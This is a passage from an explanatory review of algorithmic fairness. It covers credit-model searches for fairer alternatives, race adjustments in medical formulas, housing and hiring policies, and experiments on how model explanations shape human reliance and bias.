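For the boosted trees, one of the two proposals for dropping variables narrowed the disparity but lost a lot of accuracy, and the other lost accuracy without narrowing the disparity. The automated searches raised the adverse impact ratio by about 10 points and lowered AUC by about 2.5 points. The best models had a ratio of around 0.8 and an AUC of 0.85, and were still more accurate than the original logistic regression.

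In two of the three searches, minority approvals rose by 10 and 11 points, while majority approvals changed by at most 2 points. The resulting models wrongly rejected fewer minority applicants, but they also approved more who later defaulted, which can harm those borrowers.

The improvements held up on a second dataset, which had more minority applicants and a 15-point gap in default rates between the groups, up from 9. Companies that repeated their searches on this data without being told anyone's race found models that were nearly as good. To match the fairness of the models found with that information, they gave up another 1 or 2 points of AUC.

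The searches also made the logistic regression fairer. The approval rates in the report imply that the model's adverse impact ratio rose from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the method. For the boosted trees, the ratio rose from about 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.88. These figures are for the fairest models that each search proposed, which may have given up different amounts of accuracy, so they don't show that the logistic regression was easier to make fair. Two other versions of the logistic regression reached almost perfect parity, but with an AUC of only 0.65. The results suggest that most of the improvement in fairness came from searching for fairer models, which a lender can also do with a fairly simple model. A more complex model is more accurate, so the lender can give up more accuracy to reduce the disparity.

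Dropping variables worked so poorly because, in a file with hundreds of overlapping entries, removing one leaves others that carry much the same information. When the researchers removed variables from the logistic regression, they let an automatic method choose replacements from the full list, and some of the resulting models became both fairer and more accurate. They treat the improvement partly as a side effect of their procedure, but it also suggests that the original 44 variables were not the best available.

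The experiment made it hard for people to use their judgement. The credit bureau had hidden the names of many variables, so people at the companies often couldn't tell what a suspect variable measured or whether it made sense. Rudin's argument for interpretable models relies on people noticing such things. Blattner, Stark and colleagues say they did not evaluate the value of models that are interpretable by design. They show that removing the worst-looking variables is a poor remedy, not that understanding a model is useless.

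### When better predictions widen the gap

The best-known evidence that more flexible credit models can increase inequality comes from mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates from the predictions, machine learning increased rate differences both between and within groups.

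They considered two explanations for the wider differences. A flexible model might infer people's race from other variables, or it might be better at finding real patterns in who defaults. They attributed the differences mainly to the second.

A more accurate model can create a gap in interest rates between racial groups even if it ignores race. Suppose, as an invented example, that a simple model gives 100 borrowers the same 10% risk of default. A more flexible and accurate model, which ignores race, splits them into 50 with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. The riskier half includes 15 of the 20 minority borrowers and 35 of the 80 majority borrowers. The average prediction is still 10%, but it is now 12.5% for minority borrowers and 9.4% for majority borrowers. If interest rates follow predicted risk, minority borrowers now pay more on average than majority borrowers, although five of the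 20 get a lower rate than before and only the other 15 get a higher one.

This agrees with what Blattner, Nelson and Spiess found for their unconstrained complex model. It also resembles the two-feature college example, in which the college admitted fewer disadvantaged applicants when it used both features than when it used one. Given these results, some complex model could still be fairer than the simple one, but a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to look for it.

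Even a very flexible model can't use information that isn't in a borrower's credit file. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) cites estimates that almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults in the United States have too little credit history to receive the most widely used scores, compared with about 16% of white and Asian-American adults. Many others have thin files, with only a few accounts or a short history. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores are noisier measures of risk for historically underserved groups, mainly because of thin files and not because the models fit those groups badly.

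The FinRegLab experiments support the same conclusion. Every model ranked minority applicants less accurately than majority applicants. The difference in AUC was 6 points for the logistic regression and 5 points for both complex models, so using 15 times as many variables from the same files hardly reduced it. A lender would probably need other kinds of records to do better. This supports Kleinberg and Mullainathan's concern about discarding information, but the missing information here was never in the data, so allowing a more complex model doesn't supply it.

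A lender's errors can also favour a disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a financial technology company using a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker, which compares the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, its loans to that group should be more profitable. The company's loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than its loans to other racial groups, and its loans to men were less profitable than its loans to women. By Becker's test, the company was treating Black borrowers and men more leniently, regardless of its approval rates.

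### How far a lender should search

Recent work on less discriminatory alternatives is mostly about what counts as one and when a lender has searched hard enough. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that definitions have serious problems if they compare models without held-out data, meaning cases not used to build the models. Anyone who already knows which past borrowers repaid can design a rule that approves exactly the right people and also has equal approval rates, but that rule might be useless for new borrowers. FinRegLab avoided this problem by measuring its alternatives on separate test data.

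The definition also determines whether FinRegLab's searches succeeded. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes these alternatives as models with equal overall performance and less disparate impact. Under a strict reading, a model that loses 2.5 points of AUC would not qualify. Some of the people FinRegLab consulted proposed a looser standard, under which any fairer model could count if its accuracy fell within the acceptable range that lenders often set when they approve a model for business use. FinRegLab also raises the harder case of a model that narrows the disparity for one group and widens it for another.

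Another search might always turn up a fairer model, so a lender can object that a duty to search would never end. *Statistical Guarantees* formally defines a sufficient search and offers a procedure that a firm can use to show it has done one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) instead proposes widening the search by comparing different families of models early in development, using mortgage lending as its example. Such a comparison could include both simple and complex models, so a lender would not have to assume in advance that either kind is fairer.

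In practice, lenders largely decide for themselves when to look for a fairer model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) is based on interviews with people who work on fair lending. Many said that their firms would search for an alternative if a model failed the firm's own test for disparate impact. These tests varied, partly because regulators had not said how to do them, according to the interviewees. A firm with a lenient test may never begin a search, even if it could have found a much fairer model.

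## Simple scores and withheld information in real decisions

Researchers built most of the models in the benchmark and credit studies to compare them. Hospitals, housing agencies and employers often make real decisions with cruder tools, such as a formula with a few variables or an application form that can no longer legally ask a certain question. These cases show how human judgement enters a simple rule and, occasionally, what happened after the rule changed.

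### A five-level grade for knees

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Its developers worked with white British patients in the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. Another is that these patients have damage that the grade doesn't measure, which would be a reason to offer more of them treatment for the knee itself.

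In 2021, Emma Pierson, Sendhil Mullainathan (the co-author of the improvability theorem) and three colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain patients had reported in each knee, and then tried it on 1,295 other patients. Pain was on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean more pain. The Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points lower than the rest on average. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the researchers fitted the equation

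pain score = *a* + *b* × severity + *c* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0).

Here *c* is the gap in pain that remains between Black patients and other patients whose knees look equally bad. If a measure of severity captures the reason for the extra pain, *c* shrinks towards zero. The researchers repeated this for patients with household incomes under $50,000 and for patients without a college degree.

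| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Same Kellgren-Lawrence grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

"The pain is in the knee," Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. That overstates the results, because more than half of the racial gap remains among people with the same network score.

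The network differs from the grade in several ways. It can give any score instead of one of five, it was trained on patients' reports instead of radiologists' opinions, and it can use anything in the image. The researchers ran extra checks that partly separate the effects of these differences.

The main problem with the Kellgren-Lawrence scale is that it groups the wrong knees together; having only five grades matters much less. When the researchers sorted the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, these groups still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 4.7 times for the full scores. The two five-level scales agreed on only 49% of knees.

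Changing the label alone was not enough. Radiologists had also graded MRI scans for about a fifth of the cases, and the researchers used ten yes-or-no features from those gradings to predict pain. This approach, which is close to a simple model trained on the new label, accounted for 2% of the racial gap. On the same cases, the network accounted for 52% using only the X-rays.

A complex model trained on the old label, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, probably wouldn't have helped much either. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict that grade, and it reproduced the grade closely. They didn't report how much of the pain gap this network explained, but it likely misses most of what the grade misses. The improvement seems to have needed both patients' own reports and a model that could find things in the image that radiologists hadn't listed.

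The network's advantage over the grade also depended on which patients' knees were in the training data. The network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did when it was trained without Black patients, and an average of 4.9 times as much when it was trained on diverse sets of the same size.

The researchers then simulated a rule for considering people for knee replacement, which required both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network's score instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees counted as severe stayed the same. But they did not observe any surgeon using the score, and the score explains only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. They also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. If they could, radiologists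 might be able to add those features to their own scale, and many clinics could benefit without a neural network.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical into the patient, so laboratories usually estimate it from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. The standard American formulas used only creatinine, age, sex and race. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the race term raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% in one of the two most common formulas and 15.9% in the other.

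A GFR below 60 is a usual sign of chronic kidney disease. Suppose two patients have the same blood test result, age and sex, and each has an estimated GFR of 55 before any adjustment for race. If one of them is Black, the adjustment raises that patient's estimate to 67 or 64, depending on the formula, and only the other patient's estimate stays below 60.

The race term came from data, so it did not require any prejudice from the people who wrote the formula. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, explain that it adjusted for evidence that American adults with African ancestry had consistently higher creatinine levels. The formula's writers made a judgement when they used race to stand in for whatever caused the difference. A Brazilian consensus statement, *Estimated glomerular filtration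 rate in clinical practice*, warns that the adjustment can make kidneys look healthier than they are and so lead doctors to miss disease. It also points out that the formula had no good way to handle people who identify as multiracial.

Deleting the race term without otherwise changing the formulas creates a different error. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites a study in which formulas altered this way underestimated Black adults' kidney function by more than before. Estimates that are too low can also harm patients, because doctors use them to choose drugs and doses.

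American kidney organisations began to reconsider the race term in 2019. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how a task force spent ten months comparing 26 approaches and hearing testimony from patients and clinicians. The task force recommended a formula that researchers had refitted without race, which also changed its other coefficients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* examined the new formula in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The formula gave lower estimates of kidney function for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese descent and slightly higher ones for everyone else. Slightly more people of African ancestry were classified as having kidney disease, but classifications across the whole group hardly changed.

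The task force also wanted doctors to make more use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Estimates from cystatin C do not depend on race, but the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it. Race helps to predict kidney function when laboratories measure only creatinine. Like the admissions essay in the college example, the cystatin C test provides better information, which leaves little reason to ask about race.

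### Race in the childbirth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between having another and attempting a vaginal birth. In 2007, a research network published a calculator that estimated her chance of a successful vaginal birth from a few facts, including her age, her body mass index and the reason for her earlier caesarean. It also included two yes-or-no questions, "African-American?" and "Hispanic?", according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021).

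Answering yes to either lowered the estimate. In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) put the average difference at 5 to 15 percentage points for women who were otherwise the same. They interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four American sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 appointments. One obstetrician described a policy of offering vaginal birth only to women who scored above 63%. Under such a policy, a white woman who scored 70% would get the offer, but a Black or Hispanic woman with the same medical history might not.

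The clinicians had a medical reason to be careful with low scores. In earlier research, women who scored below 60% and attempted a vaginal birth had twice the rate of complications of similar women who scheduled a caesarean. But that research doesn't show that race should affect the score. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* reports that versions of the calculator from outside the United States left out race and ethnicity, which were found to be unimportant.

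Seeing the race questions on the screen helped people object to them. One patient, whom Rubashkin and colleagues call Beatriz, had a Hispanic mother and a white father. Her doctor remarked that she looked white and warned that marking her as Hispanic would "knock you down a few points". Her score was 56% as white and 40% as Hispanic, and the hospital used cutoffs. Beatriz concluded that the process was arbitrary. Some clinicians reached a similar view and began entering every patient as white, or stopped using the calculator. Objecting to the use of ethnicity or working around it would have been much harder if a neural network had inferred it from hundreds of entries in a medical record.

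But patients benefited from this openness only if someone showed them the calculator. When a Black patient with a score of 25% asked about a vaginal birth, her doctor at first said only that they would schedule a caesarean. She had to press for reasons before learning that race was one of them. Every doctor who used the calculator could also see its questions, but it took more than ten years for them to draw much criticism. People could read the kidney formula's race term too, and it lasted over two decades before enough of them thought it was wrong.

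In 2021, the research network replaced the calculator with a nearly identical version that doesn't use race or ethnicity. Rubashkin (2022) argues that use of the calculator was never race neutral, citing the higher caesarean rates among Black and Hispanic women. If those rates partly reflect how hospitals treat women, a formula trained on past births can perpetuate some of that treatment whether or not it uses race.

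No one knows how many women had caesareans because of the race questions. Rubashkin and colleagues state that the calculator led to fewer attempts at vaginal birth among minority patients, but their interviews can only show how this could happen, not measure it. The interviews also include an exception, in which a Black patient with a score of 12% had a vaginal birth after her doctor supported her wish for one.

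### A questionnaire for ranking homeless people

American housing agencies have far fewer places than applicants, and federal funding rules require them to rank people by need. KFF Health News reports an estimate that two-thirds of the country's local homelessness agencies still use the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire released in 2013. A caseworker asks about matters such as drug use, risky behaviour and mental illness, and the answers produce a score.

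White people tend to get higher scores, which put them nearer the front of the queue. C4 Innovations' *CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019* (2019) found this in the combined records of four local systems. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reported lower scores for Black people in Los Angeles County, where they made up about 9% of the population but 30% of homeless people.

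Anyone can read the questions, but reading them doesn't reveal the racial disparity in the scores. The questionnaire's designers decided which hardships make a person vulnerable, and they relied on what people were willing to tell a stranger. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews suggesting that the answers depend on how much people trust the caseworker. A person who has never been able to see a psychiatrist may also have no diagnosis to report. Another study cited in the paper found that white women got higher scores than Black women, although both groups were similarly likely to say that trauma or abuse had made them homeless. Researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores of different groups. The people being scored had little chance to make that comparison, because Los Angeles told its case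 managers not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire in 2020, after the county's own analysis found that the scores did little to identify the people at greatest risk. The new tool combines three machine-learning models, which use county records to predict whether someone will go to jail, enter a hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times in the next year. The models do not use race as an input. If the county has too little data about a person, a caseworker asks a shorter set of questions taken from the old questionnaire, and the person gets the higher of the two scores.

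Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the change. They also calculated what the new tool would have predicted for the earlier clients, so the first two rows of this table describe the same people.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, out of 16 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average score from the new tool, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
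| Enrolled in a housing programme, before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled in a housing programme, after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Answered the shorter questionnaire, after the change | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those who answered it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The new tool removed the gap in scores, but the gap in enrolment rates remained. Black clients enrolled at 82% of the white rate before the change and 84% after it. Much of the remaining gap involves the people who answered the shorter questionnaire. Among clients who did not answer it, the figures in the table imply that roughly 20% of Black clients enrolled, compared with about 21% of white clients.

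White clients answered the shorter questionnaire twice as often, mainly because the county had less data about them. They were also more likely to have been homeless for a long time, which affects who qualifies for some housing. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the evidence of a racial gap among people who answered the shorter questionnaire became borderline. Only 399 people answered it, and the change of tools coincided with the pandemic, so the data aren't enough to determine how much the questionnaire contributed.

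The county changed the data, the label and the kind of model at once. Any of these changes could have closed the gap in scores. Jail stays, for example, may overstate Black clients' risk in the same way as the arrest records in the Florida data. Overstated risk would hurt them in a bail hearing, but here it would move them up the housing list.

The shorter questionnaire allows a rare but rough comparison with the three models, because its designers picked the questions that best predicted the same outcomes. They also matched the scales so that a score of 10 means a similar risk on both. White clients who answered the questionnaire averaged 6.1 and Black clients averaged 5.1. Among all clients after the change, the models gave Black clients an average of 7.1 and White clients 6.6. This reversal would be expected if a few self-reported answers miss some of Black clients' needs. But caseworkers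 used the questionnaire mostly for people with little data on record, so the two sets of averages describe different people.

The medical formulas are even weaker evidence about complexity, because their replacements are as simple as the originals. They show that a short, readable rule can carry human bias, but not that a complex model with the same label would have carried less. People also chose to write about these formulas because something had gone wrong. A fault is easier to find in a formula with four inputs than in a neural network, so simple rules are probably overrepresented among known faults.

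### Job applications without criminal records

Many American states and cities have passed "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, though employers can usually still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Others feared that employers who couldn't see a record would use an applicant's race to guess whether they had one. Similarly, the college in the splitting theorem gains a reason to use group membership once it stops reading essays.

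In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect there in 2015. The jobs were low-paid and entry-level, mostly at chain shops and restaurants. Each employer received applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white one. All the applicants were men in their early twenties. Agan and Starr randomly decided whether each had a felony conviction, whether he had a one-year gap in employment, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (an equivalent certificate for people who left school early).

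Some companies had never asked about criminal records, so the bans didn't affect their application forms. In the working paper *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr used these companies as a comparison. They measured how much the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to remove the question, and subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it. This guards against mistaking a general change in the job market for an effect of the law.

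These callback rates are for the companies that removed the question. They come from *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | White advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10.7% | 11.5% | 7% |
| After the ban | 10.4% | 14.8% | 43% |

The overall callback rate for Black applicants changed little, but the rate for Black men without a conviction fell substantially, which did not happen to white men without one. Callbacks rose for men with convictions, but much more for white men than for Black men. The people who lost most were therefore those whose forms had previously included favorable information about them, as with the strong essay writers from poor schools.

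Employers did not behave exactly like the college in the mathematical model, which knows every group's true average. According to J-PAL, having a GED instead of a diploma is a much stronger sign of a criminal record than race is, yet employers called back applicants with GEDs and applicants with diplomas at about the same rate. An employer who guessed accurately would have paid more attention to the GED. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimate the racial difference in convictions. If so, removing the question about criminal records gave employers' mistaken beliefs more influence over whom they called, as well as creating an incentive for accurate statistical discrimination.

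Bias can arise this way only if a person or model can see or infer race. A scorecard that ignored both names and criminal records could not react to a name in this way, but a manager who received its score along with the application still could.

The applications also differ from real ones because Agan and Starr assigned convictions at random, so Black and white applicants were equally likely to have one. Their working paper cites estimates that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. Real Black applicants therefore have more to gain from a form that leaves out the question about convictions, but also more to lose from employers' guesses about who has one. The working paper also describes Finlay's research on states that put criminal records online. Black men without records did better afterward, but the net effect on young Black men's employment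 appeared to be negative.

### Did the bans reduce employment?

In *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied employment rather than callbacks, using differences in when places adopted bans. According to Econofact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men*, their main result was a 5.1% fall in employment among young Black men without a college degree.

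Later studies make this result look less certain. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, used the same national survey, the Current Population Survey, but extended the period to 2019. Where a ban was in force, they found the following changes in employment for Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree.

| Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 2004 to 2014 | down 3 to 4 percentage points |
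| 2014 to 2019 | up 2 points |
| 2004 to 2019 | down 2 points |

The first figure is close to Doleac and Hansen's but was only marginally significant, and the figure for the whole period was not statistically significant. Kaestner and Wang also found that the early fall came mainly from places where the ban covered only state government jobs. They reasonably doubt that such narrow laws could have affected so many people. Hardly any laws covered private employers until about 2014, so Agan and Starr's result for private companies can't explain much of a fall before then.

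*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same. But the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should be better at detecting an effect of that size, no longer showed one. The two surveys' results differed by more than chance would explain, and the working paper could not fully account for the difference.

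None of this contradicts the callback experiment. An applicant who doesn't hear from one chain may get a job at another, and most men in a national survey aren't applying to affected employers in any given month. Employers may also ignore the law. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in which 21% of businesses around Minneapolis still asked about criminal records on their application forms. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* that many bans also forbid employers from withdrawing a job offer because of a conviction that has little to do with the work. Employment figures therefore combine the effect of hiding information with the effects of other rules.

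The callback experiment is good evidence that hiding a relevant fact can make employers rely more on race at the first stage of hiring. It is still uncertain whether this left fewer Black men employed.

### Job applications without credit reports

Several American states have also stopped most employers from looking at applicants' credit reports. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, studied unemployed people who had recently been unable to pay all their essential bills. After a ban, these people found jobs at a rate about 28% higher than similar people in other states, or roughly seven weeks sooner. They also stayed in their new jobs longer. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change for other job-seekers, but couldn't rule out small losses that would cancel out the gains.

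Employers looked for substitutes for the reports. A Boston Federal Reserve study, *“No More Credit Score”: Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*, found that employers began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but the study suggests that Black workers, people under 22 and people with slightly better scores did relatively worse.

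In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found that the bans lowered Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points. Among Black people who got new jobs, the share who then lost them involuntarily rose by 4 points, which suggests that employers were choosing less well. Bartik and Nelson attribute this mainly to the quality of the evidence employers had left. They estimate that the random error in other screening tools, such as interviews, has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones.

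Phelps's formula for an employer's best estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose the formula gives an interview score a weight of 0.5 for white applicants. If the standard deviation of the error is 60% larger for Black applicants, the variance is 2.56 times as large, and their weight falls to 1 / (1 + 2.56), or about 0.28. If both groups average 50 and a white applicant and a Black applicant each score 70 in the interview, the employer rates the white applicant at 60 and the Black applicant at about 56.

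Bartik and Nelson's general result is that removing a piece of information harms the groups for whom it was most precise compared with whatever else the employer can use. The effect of a ban therefore depends on what employers use instead as well as on the information removed. A ban can also help some members of a disadvantaged group and harm others. In Friedberg and colleagues' data, Black job-seekers were more likely than others to be behind on their bills, and those who were behind could gain from a ban. But a Black job-seeker who had always paid on time lost a record that could have made up for an interview the employer misjudged.

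## Experiments with people who can see how a model works

Some clinicians in the childbirth study could see that the calculator asked about race, so they entered every patient as white to work around a bias. People who can see a model's rules could also make its use more biased, by approving the rules that fit what they already believe and overruling the rest.

### Why explanations lead back to intuition

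Selbst and Barocas distinguish between a model that nobody can follow and one that people can follow but can't make sense of. An explanation helps with the first kind but does little for the second. For example, one study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand that pattern, but it is harder to say why it holds or whether an employer should hire people because of it.

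Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually settle such questions by intuition. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that installing a browser showed that someone was an informed consumer. People will probably accept the rule if they find that story convincing and reject it if they can't think of any story. So when people demand an explanation, they tend to end up demanding that the model match what they expect.

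Some legal scholars would turn this into a formal test. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on applicants' taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a protected group. Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume the model was using musical taste as a proxy for the group unless the employer could explain the link with performance. Selbst and Barocas object that musical taste might instead reflect some unmeasured trait that matters for the job. Computer scientists often take the opposite approach, keeping a strange pattern unless it is obviously a mistake.

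A test based on intuition would catch some proxies for race or sex. But it would also discard real patterns that nobody can yet explain, including some that might help people whom familiar measures underrate. The neural network that found more damage in Black patients' knees would have trouble passing, because its developers couldn't say what it detected in the X-rays. But a biased pattern that matched a common stereotype might pass easily, because people would already have an explanation for it.

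### Catching a model's mistakes

One of the main arguments for showing people how a model works is that they will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. They chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

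People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference, calculated in the same way, was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and fourth. It disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and in the fourth when a message pointed out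 the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

The formula did help the researchers. They could see how much the model added to its predicted price for each bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with too many. Caruana's team likewise found the asthma problem by inspecting a model's general patterns. Understanding a model may therefore be more useful for finding its faults than for using it to work through a series of cases.

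These experiments did not test fairness. Still, a standard list of features describes a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment poorly, as it does Elstner and Potthast's 89-year-old gymnast. If seeing the formula makes caseworkers less likely to notice unusual people, the resulting mistakes could mainly affect small minorities.

The way a model is presented can affect how people use it, even when every version is readable. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a score or as a list of alternative rules. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using non-whole numbers, people treated it much as they treated the rules.

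*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* found in its experiments that, in some situations, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice. It argues that people decide whether reading an explanation is worth the effort.

### Highlighting gendered words

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) looks at who gains and loses when people see a model's reasons. In the experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each correct answer. An AI recommended an answer every time, and its mistakes matched gender stereotypes. It labelled three of the four women professors as teachers and three of the four men teachers as professors, and it was right about everyone else.

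A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlights on task-related words, such as "research" and "students". The rest saw the recommendations with highlights on words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies, and the researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer.

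Neither kind of highlight made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Participants were right 59% of the time without highlights, 57% with task-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted. But the highlights changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of women professors for teachers, compared with 22% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 percentage points to 10, and task-related highlights widened it.

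McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI's recommendation than people who saw task-related words. Those who saw gendered words were more likely to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They mistook fewer women professors for teachers but, it seems, more men professors. Across both groups, participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. Among those who saw gendered words, feeling that the AI was unfair increased good and bad overrides in about the same proportion.

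This is some evidence that people use what they see in a model to act on their own beliefs. Here, they believed that gender shouldn't influence the answer, and acting on that belief narrowed a disparity because the AI's mistakes had followed gender stereotypes. If a model had used gender to correct a disparity, the same reaction could have undone the correction.

That matters for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, since many of the rules it supports treat people with the same features differently depending on their group. Anyone reading such a rule would see this and might object. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which people disliked models that used race or gender. In some of these studies, people changed their minds after learning that leaving out this information could hurt disadvantaged groups, or that including it could equalise error rates. Seeing which features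 a model uses may therefore mislead people about its fairness unless they also see its results for each group.

The task-related highlights are more worrying. Participants who saw them received the same stereotyped recommendations as everyone else, but the sensible-looking words seem to have made them more willing to accept some of the errors. The model did use these words, so the problem would remain even if every explanation were accurate.

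### Direct bias and bias through a proxy

A proxy for gender may be harder to recognise in an explanation than gender itself. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the two in an experiment with 350 online participants. They used loan records from Prosper, an American lending website. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers invented one for each borrower, making women more likely than men to have repaid late. One model used this invented gender. Another instead used the borrower's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

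Each participant first judged ten applicants with help from one of these models. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. This table shows how the chart changed people's answers.

| | Model that used gender | Model that used college |
|---|---|---|
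| Rating of the model's fairness | down 0.89 points | no significant change |
| Share of women expected to repay on time | down 13 percentage points | down 7 percentage points |
| Share of men expected to repay on time | no significant change | no significant change |
| Women's share divided by men's share | down 0.13 | down 0.10 |

People's decisions became less favourable to women whether the model used gender or college. The chart helped them see that the model was unfair when it used gender, but they didn't notice the unfairness when it used college. The chart raised measured accuracy by 4 points for the gender model and 2 points for the college model, but that measure treats the invented link between gender and repayment as real.

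Some participants who saw the chart adopted the model's assumptions. Without the chart, participants tended to rely on their own ideas about which colleges were good, but one who saw it complained that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". If people mainly used their understanding of a model to bring in their own beliefs, the chart should have made them depart from the model more often. Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment on rental housing in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the researchers took the model away.

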